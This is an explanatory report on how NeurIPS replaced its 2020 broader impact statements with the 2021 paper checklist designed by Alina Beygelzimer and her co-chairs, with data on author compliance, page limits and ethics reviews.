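# Alina Beygelzimer and the NeurIPS 2021 paper checklist that replaced broader impact statements

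## What did NeurIPS ask of authors before 2021?

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a broader impact statement, a separate section on how the work might benefit or harm society. In 2021 its program chairs, Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, replaced that section with a paper checklist for authors to fill in, with questions on limitations, possible harms, research ethics and reproducibility.

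Program chairs run a conference's call for papers and review process for one year and make the final decisions on papers. The job carries a lot of influence at NeurIPS because so many authors have to follow the chairs' rules. Authors submitted more than 9,400 full papers in 2020, after five years of growth at roughly 40% a year, according to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). The checklist was only one of the changes in 2021. *Changes to the Review Process* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) also announced that all reviewing would move to a new software platform. Area chairs are senior reviewers who each oversee the reviews of a group of papers, and they would no longer reject weak-looking papers before review, because a 2020 experiment had shown that about 6% of those papers would have been accepted.

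On her home page, Beygelzimer gives her field as machine learning and algorithms and her post as Principal Research Scientist at Yahoo! Research in New York. She has published on topics such as active learning, which concerns how to choose the training examples most worth labeling. She came to the checklist through conference organizing, and NeurIPS's *2019 Organizing Committee* lists her as one of that year's program co-chairs, also at Yahoo! Research. All four 2021 program chairs signed both of the 2021 posts, so they share the credit and blame for the reasoning behind the checklist. Beygelzimer does not appear to have published any statement on the checklist by herself, and the papers about NeurIPS reviewing in *Alina Beygelzimer*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, all have co-authors.

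### The reproducibility program of 2019

NeurIPS had a checklist before it had impact statements. In 2019 the conference set up a program to make published results easier to repeat, which Beygelzimer and seven co-authors described in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020). The worry was that researchers often could not get the same results as their colleagues, even though the experiments ran entirely on computers. The data or code might be unavailable, for instance, or a paper might describe the training procedure too loosely or report only the better results.

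The program had three parts. Under a new code policy, the organizers expected, but did not require, authors to release their code by the deadline for the final version if their paper was accepted and had a new algorithm. About 40% of papers came with code at submission and 74.4% at the final deadline, up from less than half the year before. The second part was a challenge in which volunteers, sometimes whole university classes, signed up to reproduce 173 of the accepted papers. The third was the Machine Learning Reproducibility checklist, which authors had to complete at submission and again with the final version. They answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about their methods, data, code and results, and could add a comment.

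On the checklist, authors said they had clearly defined the measures they reported for 87% of papers, but they judged error bars, the usual way to show how much a result varies, not applicable for 36%. The organizers asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a submission, and 34% said yes. Papers with "yes" answers tended to get accepted more often, but Pineau and colleagues warned that a paper's topic or its reviewers' expectations might explain that. They had no conclusive evidence that any part of the program had improved the papers, and they listed the accuracy of authors' answers as an open question. As a partial check, at least one reviewer confirmed that code was supplied in 71.5% of the cases where authors said they had submitted it. In the remaining cases, some authors may have answered falsely, and some reviewers may have overlooked a link.

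### The broader impact rule of 2020

The reproducibility questions were about whether a result was sound. A year later, new program chairs Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Raia Hadsell, Maria-Florina Balcan and Hsuan-Tien Lin added a requirement about the work's effects on society. The call for papers required authors to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The organizers argued that machine learning now affected so much of society that researchers had to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the benefits (announcement quoted in Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*).

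The broader impact statement did not count toward the page limit. If a paper was very theoretical, or too general to have a particular application in view, its authors could write that a discussion of broader impact was not applicable. NeurIPS gave little other official guidance. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) note that the conference mostly pointed authors to outside material: two unofficial guides, a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues to bring negative impacts into peer review, and one earlier paper that ended with a similar passage.

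Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS requirement with similar efforts in other fields. University ethics boards review research on human subjects before it starts, but they consider harm to the participants, not what others may later do with the findings. Some computer networking conferences assess how researchers treated users and their data. Funders such as the US National Science Foundation ask about effects on society, but mostly the good ones. NeurIPS was unusual in asking about both good and bad effects, far into the future, for nearly all papers. Its weakness was that authors were asked when they submitted a paper, after the research was finished.

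Prunkl and colleagues cited a precedent that seems to foreshadow what happened at NeurIPS. A British research funder had asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list possible environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Very few applicants mentioned environmental impacts, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews they said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Prunkl and colleagues still saw possible benefits for NeurIPS, because researchers know their methods well enough to spot some misuses early, and the habit of reflecting might in time change what they choose to work on. But they also thought that researchers might come to treat ethics as a formality at the end of a project, or resent the requirement.

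### Could NeurIPS reject a paper over ethics?

In their answers to authors' questions, the NeurIPS organizers promised that no submission would "be rejected solely on the basis of the Broader Impact Statement", though they asked reviewers to check whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately. But the conference could reject a submission if the work itself raised ethical concerns, "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", according to the call for papers, which Ofer quoted at the time in the LessWrong post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethics review by specialists. Littman, speaking for the conference in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), explained that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from those specialists to be accepted.

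The two rules are easy to confuse. Nanayakkara and colleagues saw a conflict between the promise and the call for papers, and thought an author's statement could plausibly have led reviewers to flag the paper.

NeurIPS introduced ethics reviews and possible rejection on ethical grounds in 2020, although *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (Liu et al., 2022) lists them among the changes made in 2021. The 2020 program chairs published an account of the first round, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow quotes at length in his blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021) and Prunkl and colleagues also summarize. The chairs had appointed an ethics advisor and 22 ethics reviewers. Thirteen papers received an ethics review. The conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on the condition that the authors make changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. The NeurIPS ethics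 guidelines for the following year (NeurIPS, 2021) also describe the 2020 process as having "a separate track to handle papers flagged for ethical reasons". By NeurIPS's count, rejections on ethical grounds fell to one in 2021.

The count of thirteen papers, out of more than 9,400, understates how often reviewers had concerns, because the ethics reviewers saw a flagged paper only if it had also earned strong technical reviews. The other flagged papers were probably headed for rejection anyway. The chairs' account also shows that, despite the promise about the statement, a poor one could hold up a paper once a reviewer had flagged it. Some of the seven conditionally accepted papers needed a thorough rewrite of the broader impact section, with a clearer discussion of risks.

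Fortnow was uneasy about the four rejections. The authors might have violated professional ethics or relied on biased data, but he had not seen the process and could not tell which criteria the conference had used. He saw "a fine line" between rejecting papers for those reasons and rejecting them because their questions were unwelcome. The chairs' published figures do not show which reasons applied to the four papers.

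### What authors wrote

Because the rule was mandatory, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) could collect statements from all 1,898 accepted papers for *AI Ethics Statements*. To count how many authors had in effect declined to write one, they assumed any statement over 60 words was a real attempt, then read and labeled the other 361 by hand. They classed 185 as opt-outs, or 10% of all papers.

The exact figure depends on some judgment calls, but its rough size does not. The researchers found 74 statements ambiguous, such as one that mentioned that a method "brings risk" without elaborating, and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The share would have been about 7% if they had counted none of the 74 and about 11% if they had counted all of them. The researchers' method cannot detect an opt-out if the author wrote more than 60 words explaining why the question did not apply.

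The opt-out rate varied widely by field. 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimization papers opted out, compared with 2% in applications and 1% in the social aspects of machine learning (one paper out of 77). The organizers had told theorists that they could skip the task, and three quarters of them wrote something anyway, so the theory figure doesn't necessarily mean the rule failed.

The statements were usually short, with a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, where some of the authors had worked mainly on analyzing misuse, fairness and energy use. Other teams were free to do the same but were not rewarded for it, and Ashurst and colleagues concluded that the process in many ways encouraged authors to do the minimum.

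Authors also tended to emphasize the positive. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" against 0.6 of "limitation". The measure is crude, as they acknowledge, because an author can say that a method could help in healthcare, or name surveillance as a use, without using any of the listed words.

Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a random sample of 300 broader impact statements and sorted the contents into themes. They also found that the statements leaned toward benefits. Some authors mentioned only benefits, others added a brief caveat near the end, and a few said outright that their work had no negative effects on society. The most common theme was efficiency, in 30% of the sample, and authors often treated it as good in itself without saying whom it would help. Bias and fairness came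 up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19% and the environment in 10%. Effects on jobs and on the media, including misinformation, were rare, at 6% each.

About a fifth of the 300 statements included some advice on how to use the work, or AI in general, safely and effectively. Nearly two thirds mentioned who might be affected, even if only by naming a field such as medicine. Machine learning papers used to offer less than this. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite earlier research which found that influential papers extremely rarely discussed societal benefits or harms openly. They also suspect that most authors wrote the statement at the end of the project, when it could no longer change the work, though the late announcement of the rule may have left them little choice.

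### What authors thought of the rule

Some observers outside the field were pleased. Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, saw "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things", in a December 2020 news article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Researchers themselves disagreed, and the best-known evidence on their views is a small survey reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020). Abuhamad and Rheault, who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, circulated an anonymous questionnaire through research mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. Of the 50 people who answered, 74% had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

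Most of those who had submitted spent under two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help. More than three quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers were supposed to judge it. 56% said "broader impact" was not the right way to frame the requirement, while 44% said it was. 92% said that examples of statements would have helped them most.

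Some complaints were scathing. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote, and another called the statement "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers". Others objected more modestly that they did not feel qualified to judge the effects of their work on society. Some supporters valued the thinking more than the resulting text. One wrote that the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

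The 56% represents 28 of the 50 respondents. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the survey cannot establish that most NeurIPS authors rejected the framing. The sample was also not random, because people chose whether to respond, and those with strong feelings in either direction were probably more likely to do so. Abuhamad and Rheault acknowledge that the sample was small, and they did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors as a whole. The preference for examples is too lopsided to be explained by the small sample size, though self-selection could have inflated it. The survey is better evidence of the kinds of reaction that existed than of how common each one was.

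Abuhamad and Rheault wrote up their work for a workshop on broader impacts at the 2020 conference. Beygelzimer and colleagues later named that workshop and the conference's own survey of authors among the sources they used to decide what to ask for in 2021.

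## What did Beygelzimer and her co-chairs change, and why?

Beygelzimer and her three fellow program chairs announced the paper checklist on March 26, 2021, in the first of a series of blog posts about organizing that year's conference. They called the 2019 reproducibility program and the 2020 broader impact statements "a huge step forward for the community" and wrote that they wanted to build on both. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, one of the program chairs who introduced the statements in 2020, oversaw the whole conference as general chair in 2021.

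### The evidence behind the change

The chairs had read authors' feedback from a 2020 NeurIPS survey, followed that year's NeurIPS workshop on broader impacts, looked at similar efforts in other research communities, and talked with researchers inside and outside NeurIPS. Partnership on AI, one of the workshop's hosts, wrote in its post *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* that the workshop lasted a full day and consisted mostly of panel discussions on topics such as impact statements, publication norms and the harms of AI.

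The chairs concluded that authors wanted clearer guidance on what responsible research involves, but also "more flexibility" in writing about it. These wishes conflict somewhat, since more guidance usually means more instructions. The chairs therefore asked authors more specific questions but let them decide how to answer and where in the paper to discuss each issue.

The strength of the evidence is hard to judge because the chairs gave no survey figures, such as how many authors responded or what share wanted a change. They also did not report the questions. A separate small survey by Abuhamad and Rheault also found a demand for clearer instructions.

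The 2020 statements are better evidence that authors needed guidance. Ashurst and colleagues found that authors had interpreted the task very differently. Some wrote only about effects on their own technical field, others only about immediate impacts, such as those within six months, and a few wrote about reproducibility. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that NeurIPS had not made clear which parts of responsible research it was asking about, and they recommended handling reproducibility, the protection of human subjects and later effects on society separately. The checklist does roughly that, but it can't have been based on their analysis, which appeared months after the chairs' announcement.

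Ashurst and colleagues also suggest that negative attitudes toward the statements, which had drawn some backlash on social media, may have contributed to the change. Their only evidence for the link is that the chairs mentioned author feedback. It's a reasonable guess, since "more flexibility" could be a polite way to summarize angry survey comments, but nobody can check it without the survey results. If the chairs were responding to hostility, they gave in only partly, because they still required every author to answer a question about harms.

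### The 18 questions

The NeurIPS 2021 paper checklist had 18 questions in five groups. All authors had to complete it, but they could mark a question "n/a" if it did not apply to their paper.

| Group | Number of questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| All authors | 4 | Whether the main claims match the paper's contributions; limitations; possible negative societal impacts; whether the paper follows the ethics review guidelines |
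| Theoretical results | 2 | Full assumptions; complete proofs |
| Experiments | 4 | Code, data and instructions; training details; error bars; computing resources |
| Existing or new assets (such as code, data and models) | 5 | Credit to the creators; licenses; any new assets supplied with the paper; consent from the people in the data; personal information or offensive content |
| Crowdsourcing and human subjects | 3 | Instructions to participants; risks and ethics board approval; pay |

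The question on societal impact reads: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" A year earlier, NeurIPS had also required authors to consider benefits. Its 2020 template suggested discussing who might benefit, who might be put at a disadvantage, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method took advantage of biases in the data. In their 2021 post, the chairs instead gave examples of harms: malicious or unintended uses such as disinformation and surveillance, the environmental impact of training huge models, and problems with fairness, privacy and security.

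The chairs did not explain why they left out benefits. A likely reason is that authors needed no encouragement to write about them, since the 2020 statements already leaned so far toward benefits. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that some authors had confused the statement with the "broader impacts" part of a grant application, where researchers are mostly expected to describe the good their project will do. That confusion was unlikely with the 2021 question because it did not ask about benefits.

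The chairs also said they wanted to widen the scope to other aspects of responsible research. As a result, societal impact went from a section of its own to one question in 18. Some of the other questions also cover ethics, such as those on consent, offensive content and pay. But these mostly concern people who took part in the research or whose data it used, while the 2020 statement was largely about how the research might later affect everyone else.

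### The reasons for the design

Beygelzimer and colleagues wanted authors to "think about, hopefully address, but at least document" the weaknesses and possible harms of their work, with as little burden as possible, so most of the questions are about disclosure. For example, authors had to say whether they had described their work's limitations, but did not have to show that the limitations were minor. They could add a short justification to each answer and point to the relevant part of the paper.

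Questions like these are quick to answer, and a reviewer can check the answers against the paper. But a "yes" shows little about the quality of the discussion. Someone who wrote a page on possible misuse and someone who dismissed the idea in one sentence could both truthfully say that they had discussed negative impacts.

The chairs generally preferred "yes" to "no", but said "no" was sometimes fine and "not a grounds for rejection". They acknowledged that some cases would not fit a yes-or-no answer and asked authors to use their best judgment. If a "no" could get a paper rejected, authors would have a strong incentive to answer "yes" even when it was untrue, although the chairs did not make that argument.

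They later filled in the checklist for their own report, which gives a good idea of how they meant it to work. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same randomly chosen 10% of the 2021 submissions. On the checklist, they answered "yes" to ten of the 18 questions, "n/a" to six and "no" to two. They answered "no" on releasing their data, because it contained personal information and they had agreed to restrict access to it, and on reporting their computing resources, because the experiment needed little computing. They answered "yes" on error bars but acknowledged that one of their graphs had none.

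The chairs answered "yes" to the question about negative societal impacts and pointed to a short section of the report, where they acknowledged that the experiment had added about 10% to the program committee's workload and that the conference had accepted 92 papers it would otherwise have rejected. They argued that the extra papers had not meaningfully lowered the quality of the program, given how inconsistent reviewers' decisions were. This is a fairly easy case because the harms were small and had already happened, whereas researchers writing an ordinary machine learning paper have to guess what strangers might do with their method.

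The chairs put the checklist at the end of the conference's template for LaTeX, the typesetting system that all NeurIPS authors had to use. Each question had a placeholder for the answer. The chairs hoped that authors would notice the questions while still writing and so think about responsible research early on. Having the answers in the same document also let authors link them to sections of the paper and made it easier for reviewers to take them into account. If a paper was accepted, its authors could choose whether to keep the checklist as an appendix in the published version.

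The checklist probably helped less with timing than the chairs hoped, because they announced it nine weeks before the deadline for full papers, when many teams must already have chosen their data and run experiments. A question about error bars can still improve a paper at that stage, but one about consent may come too late. Researchers who know the questions from one year can plan for them in the next.

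The chairs did not write all the questions from scratch. They took ideas, and sometimes exact wording, from several earlier tools:

- the 2019 machine learning reproducibility checklist
- datasheets for datasets, which record how and why someone put a dataset together
- model cards, which are short documents on what a trained model is for and how well it works
- guidance on reporting negative impacts from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists
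- ethics review questions from NAACL, a conference on language processing

Dozens of NeurIPS researchers and some experts in AI ethics gave input. Volunteers then tried out the questions and the template, some on their own papers. The chairs revised the checklist repeatedly to keep it simple and thorough. They did not publish results from the pilot, such as how long the volunteers took. They expected the checklist to have flaws and hoped that later program chairs would improve it.

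Finally, because reviewers may use a weakness that authors admit as a reason to reject their paper, the chairs promised to tell reviewers that authors "should be rewarded, rather than punished" for being open about limitations and possible harms. NeurIPS gave reviewers nearly the same instruction in its 2022 guidelines, and suggested they could use the checklist when writing a review.

The 2021 review form, which Beygelzimer and colleagues reprint in their report, had a mandatory field on whether the authors had adequately addressed the limitations and potential negative societal impact of their work. If they had not, the reviewer was supposed to suggest improvements. So reviewers still had to judge the discussion of harms, even though authors only had to say whether they had included one. The form had no separate score for this, only an overall rating from 1 to 10, and each reviewer had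 to decide how much credit to give authors for being candid.

### The page limit

In 2020, a submission could have eight pages of content, and the broader impact statement went on additional pages. In 2021, the chairs raised the limit to nine pages, but any impact discussion in the paper had to fit within them. Only the references and the checklist could go beyond page nine. In both years, authors of accepted papers got one more page for the final version.

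NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* for 2021 said the increase was meant to give authors room to address the checklist questions. In their post, the chairs encouraged authors to prioritize societal impacts in the extra space, but they could not enforce this, and a team with little to say about harms could fill the page with more experiments. The call also warned that papers over the limit might face desk rejection, which is rejection without review.

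The extra page was more than enough for a discussion of the length typical in 2020, but not for one as long as the statement in the GPT-3 paper. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS said that the discussion could go anywhere in the paper, including the introduction, the conclusion, a section of its own or, "if appropriate", the supplemental material. The supplement was a separate file, due a week after the paper, and did not count toward the nine-page limit. But reviewers did not have to read it, so a long discussion there might have had few readers.

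The chairs let authors put the impact discussion wherever it fit most naturally, because feedback had called for flexibility. Ashurst and colleagues saw some merit in this, because a separate section after the main text cuts the discussion off from the research. But they also pointed out that the discussion now had to compete for space with whatever else authors wanted to put on the extra page.

### An invented example

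Two made-up papers show how the rules differed in practice. The sample answers are also invented, apart from one sentence that NeurIPS itself suggested.

Suppose a team has trained a model to generate realistic photographs of faces. It used pictures from a photo-sharing website and paid online workers to rate the results. Under the 2020 rules, the team fills eight pages with its method and experiments, then adds a half-page section headed "Broader Impact". Following the template's suggestions, it might write: "Game and film studios could use our model to create background characters. Scammers could use it to make fake profiles. Our training data contains few people over 60, so the model may generate older faces badly."

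Under the 2021 rules, the team doesn't need the section, or the sentence about game and film studios. It could move the other two sentences to its conclusion. The paper would then still be under nine pages, with more than half a page left for other material. The team would also have to complete the checklist, where its answers might include these:

- **Negative societal impacts:** "Yes. See the conclusion, where we discuss fake profiles."
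- **Consent:** "No. The website's users agreed to its terms, but we did not ask them individually."
- **Personal information or offensive content:** "Yes. We explain in Section 3 that the photographs show identifiable people."
- **Pay:** "Yes. We paid raters about $15 an hour."

The 2020 template did not specifically ask about consent or pay, so the team could easily have written a good broader impact statement without mentioning either. Its "no" on consent would not by itself justify rejection, but it might well lead a reviewer to flag the paper for ethics review.

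A second team has proved a new bound on how many examples a certain kind of algorithm needs in order to learn. In 2020 it still had to include a broader impact statement, but it could meet that requirement by copying a sentence NeurIPS (2020) offered for such cases: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

The 2021 rules gave the team more questions to answer but required hardly any more thought about society. The team could leave societal impact out of the paper. It would answer "yes" to both theory questions and point to its assumptions and proofs. It would mark all 12 questions on experiments, assets and human subjects "n/a", and probably the one on societal impact too, perhaps with the comment "Our result is general and has no particular application." It would also gain a full page for technical material.

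### Why societal impact can feel remote

The theory team might sincerely have nothing to say. The chairs discussed this difficulty later in 2021, when they announced three panels for the December conference. One, titled "How should a machine learning researcher think about AI ethics?", included researchers from universities, companies and a research institute. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Plenary Panels* that societal impact "can feel distant from the day-to-day work of an individual researcher", and gave two main reasons.

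One is that the impact is usually indirect. Most papers present general-purpose methods, such as optimization algorithms, and the ethical problems become visible only in applications, such as surveillance systems. The other is that the impact tends to come from many papers together, so it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed. If a surveillance system relies on 50 published techniques, each of the 50 teams can reasonably say that the system would have worked almost as well without its technique.

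This problem affects the checklist as much as the broader impact statement, because both require authors to consider one paper at a time. The chairs added that the usual safeguards, such as ethics boards, do not always suit machine learning. They wrote that some problematic practices, such as inappropriate uses of data, had become so normal in the field that it could be hard to say where to draw the line. They hoped the panel would help the community develop shared norms and give individual researchers "concrete guidance".

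## Did authors and reviewers still address possible harms in 2021?

Far fewer papers discussed societal impact after NeurIPS dropped the mandatory section in 2021. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found an impact discussion in 768 of the 2,334 accepted papers it searched, or 32.9%. Under the 2020 mandate, 90% of accepted papers included some attempt at a broader impact statement.

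### How big was the drop?

Authors could now discuss impacts anywhere in the paper, so Liu and colleagues could not rely on a section heading to find these discussions. They wrote a program that searched each published paper, and any supplement in PDF form, for five phrases: "broader impact", "societal impact", "broad impact", "social impact" and "negative impact". When the program found one, it copied the text from there to the next section heading. The researchers assumed that a paper with none of the phrases had no impact discussion.

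This method can miss papers that discuss harms in other words. A paragraph headed "Ethical considerations", on how stalkers might misuse a tracking method, could contain none of the five phrases. To check for such omissions, Liu and colleagues read 12 random papers from the 1,566 that the program had not flagged and found no impact discussion in any of them. The closest was an introduction that mentioned real-world applications to motivate the work.

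Finding no missed impact discussions in a sample of only 12 papers rules out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 22%. If the program had missed a discussion in 22% of the papers it passed over, it would have missed about 345 papers, and the true share would be about 48%, still far below 90%.

The program could also have counted too many papers. "Negative impact" is a common phrase in technical writing, as in "noise has a negative impact on accuracy". And if authors kept the checklist in the published version, the paper would contain the words "societal impacts" even if it didn't discuss them. Liu and colleagues do not mention this problem. But they compared the program's output with 72 of the original papers, read 340 extracts while working out their categories, and then corrected the program, so they would probably have noticed if this happened often.

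The figures for the two years also measure slightly different things. Liu and colleagues counted some passages as impact discussions that would have been opt-outs in the 2020 figures. In 7.8% of the discussions they read closely, the authors wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact. Including such passages makes 2021 look a little better than it was. On the other hand, authors who could think only of benefits had no reason to write anything in 2021, because the checklist question was about harms. Others may have addressed harms in a checklist comment and then left the checklist out of the published paper, so a search would miss it.

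Even an exact count would not show what caused the drop, because NeurIPS changed several rules at once. It stopped requiring broader impact statements, removed the separate section and the extra space outside the page limit, and stopped asking about benefits. Ending the requirement was probably the main cause. In 2020 even authors with nothing to say had to write something, so some of the text that disappeared was filler.

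Authors who chose to discuss impacts in 2021 wrote slightly less than those who had to in 2020. The median discussion in the main text was 113 words long, compared with just under 140 for the 2020 statements.

### What the discussions contained

Liu and colleagues closely read a random sample of 231 impact discussions. In 14%, authors described how malicious people might use the work. The same few examples kept coming up, mainly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, although one team raised biochemical weapons. In 18%, authors warned about using the method for the wrong task or outside the conditions it was designed for.

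Authors wrote about positive impacts in 36% of the sampled papers, even though NeurIPS had asked only about negative ones. They also mentioned harms in most of these papers, and they claimed in only two papers that the benefits outweighed the harms.

Authors rarely suggested ways to reduce harm. They proposed mitigation in 11% of the discussions and had carried it out in 2.2%, or five papers. One of the five teams, worried about the energy needed to train large models, had developed an approximation that required much less computing. If the sample is representative, authors proposed mitigation in about 86 of the year's 2,334 papers and carried it out in about 17. Many harms are hard for a single paper's authors to prevent, but the conference had asked authors in its ethics guidelines to discuss mitigation.

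Liu and colleagues argue that authors often placed the problem outside their own control. Some left it to practitioners, whom they told to take "care" without explaining how. Others left it to future research, or to their whole subfield. One team wrote that clustering methods in general have problems with fairness and privacy, but that its own work should not add any new ones. Liu and colleagues worry that writing such passages may strengthen researchers' belief that the consequences are not their responsibility. They did not test this, and their reading of some passages seems harsh. For example, they cite a team's warning that its image-denoising method might not work on noise found in real environments. That warning is useful, and the checklist had a separate question about such limitations.

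The clustering team's argument isn't necessarily an evasion either. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommended that authors focus on what their own paper newly makes possible and cite other work on the risks they share with their field. It suggested that a short statement with a citation might be enough for a small advance. By that standard, the clustering team needed a good reference more than a longer discussion.

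Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the studies of both the 2020 and the 2021 papers, later made a similar proposal. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Hullman argued that authors have little incentive to be frank about harms, are often untrained in social questions, and may add the statement at the last minute. Hullman suggested that they discuss impacts in their review of related work and cite existing critical research, because authors already know how to write such reviews and reviewers know how to judge them. One commenter objected that authors would copy the same few citations from paper to paper.

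Some evidence suggests that a narrower question can work better. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined NeurIPS papers that used crowdsourcing, where researchers pay online workers for small tasks. Of the 34 such papers in 2020, 4 disclosed payments and 6 discussed review by an ethics board. The 2021 checklist asked about both. Payment disclosures rose sharply that year, but other ethics disclosures did not increase significantly. With so few papers, a moderate increase could have gone undetected. Pay is also easy to report, since it takes only a number.

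### Reactions to the new rule

Few people published a reaction to the change in 2021, and the most detailed came from Ashurst and colleagues. Besides their concern that impact discussions would have to compete for space, they warned that it might be harder to monitor how researchers addressed societal impact without a clearly labeled section, and the uncertainty in the 32.9% figure supports that warning.

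The shorter discussions are consistent with competition for space but don't prove it. There is also little sign that the new rule led authors to integrate societal questions with the research itself, which Ashurst and colleagues had seen as its advantage. Liu and colleagues note that impact discussions often appeared near the end of papers, as the 2020 statements had, and 28.9% of the papers with a discussion had one in an appendix.

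Partnership on AI was more positive, calling the checklist "a positive step towards providing more structure for researchers and reviewers" in its May 2021 recommendations. But it suggested that conferences consider being more flexible about length to make room for impact discussions. It cited as an example the 2020 page-limit exemption, which NeurIPS had ended six weeks earlier.

*A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), by Partnership on AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CIFAR, describes a February 2022 workshop where conference organizers and ethics experts discussed the drawbacks of checklists. The participants, who included Ranzato, worried that researchers would focus on the concrete items in a checklist and neglect harms that are harder to identify. They also feared that conferences would treat checklists as sufficient and drop impact statements, as NeurIPS already had. Still, they thought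 checklists helped people get started, and recommended using them with open-ended statements.

The first worry applies only partly to the NeurIPS checklist. Its question about negative societal impacts let authors name any harm they chose. The more concrete items were about how authors had done the research.

### The ethics guidelines

NeurIPS also gave authors and reviewers written ethics guidelines in 2021. In 2020 it had shared guidance with the ethics reviewers but published no criteria. Nanayakkara and colleagues, Prunkl and colleagues, and Partnership on AI had asked for more structure or transparency. The NeurIPS board had Ranzato, the general chair, form a committee to draft them. Its members were three AI ethics researchers, two legal scholars and two machine learning researchers, one of whom was Beygelzimer.

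According to NeurIPS, the committee divided the guidelines into two parts. The first covers possible effects on society, such as whether a method could directly help someone injure living beings or cause serious environmental damage. The second covers how researchers do their work, including whether their data contains personal information or bias against protected groups. The guidelines were broader than the checklist question in that the committee wanted authors to describe potential benefits as well as risks.

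### How the ethics review worked

Ethics reviews gave the conference a way to catch harms that authors had not addressed. In a December 2021 NeurIPS retrospective, the four program chairs and the two ethics review chairs, Samy Bengio and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, wrote that the reviews were "educational, not prohibitive". They wanted to prompt reflection, so every flagged paper was supposed to get an ethics review, even if it was likely to be rejected on technical grounds. This was a change from 2020 that required many more ethics reviewers, and the chairs recruited 105, up from 22.

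The process had four steps:

1. A reviewer or area chair flagged the paper. Reviewers did this by ticking a box on the review form, and could choose from seven areas of concern, such as privacy, legal compliance and harmful applications.
2. An algorithm assigned the paper to two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise. On average, each ethics reviewer had four or five papers.
3. The ethics reviewers posted their comments, and the authors, the other reviewers and the area chair could reply.
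4. The area chair considered the ethics reviews along with the technical ones. In the few most serious cases, the program chairs and ethics review chairs made the decision together.

Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%) for ethics review; 250 received at least one review and 202 received the intended two. The chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one other paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. In a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which joined the process late, ten papers were flagged and one was rejected partly for ethical reasons.

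Some authors had said too little about surveillance or realistic fake faces or voices. Others had used datasets that the creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, had not explained where their data came from, or appeared to have mistreated the workers who labeled it.

Liu and colleagues analyzed all 96 publicly available ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. Two thirds recommended adding material, and only 6% recommended removing any. About half asked authors to identify or discuss an issue, while 27% asked for steps to mitigate one. Some ethics reviewers complained that a paper had no impact discussion, and one suggested adding it to the conclusion. For those papers, the ethics review partly restored the 2020 requirement, but 97% of submissions did not receive an ethics review.

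Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in each reply they accepted at least some of the suggestions. One team agreed to replace a withdrawn image dataset, explaining that it had used the dataset only because an earlier paper had. These results probably make authors look more cooperative than they were overall. The public reviews include those of every accepted paper that had an ethics review, but the reviews of 215 rejected papers remained private. Authors awaiting a decision also have good reason to agree with a reviewer, and nobody checked the promised changes before acceptance unless the acceptance was conditional.

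### Did reviewers flag the right papers?

The chairs considered this their biggest challenge. Only eight papers had flags from more than one reviewer. The chairs' experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same 882 papers, is a clearer test of agreement. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers.

If both committees had flagged papers at random, they would have agreed on about 0.6 papers on average (23 × 22 ÷ 882). An overlap of three or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the flags carried some information. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13% of the time, so whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it.

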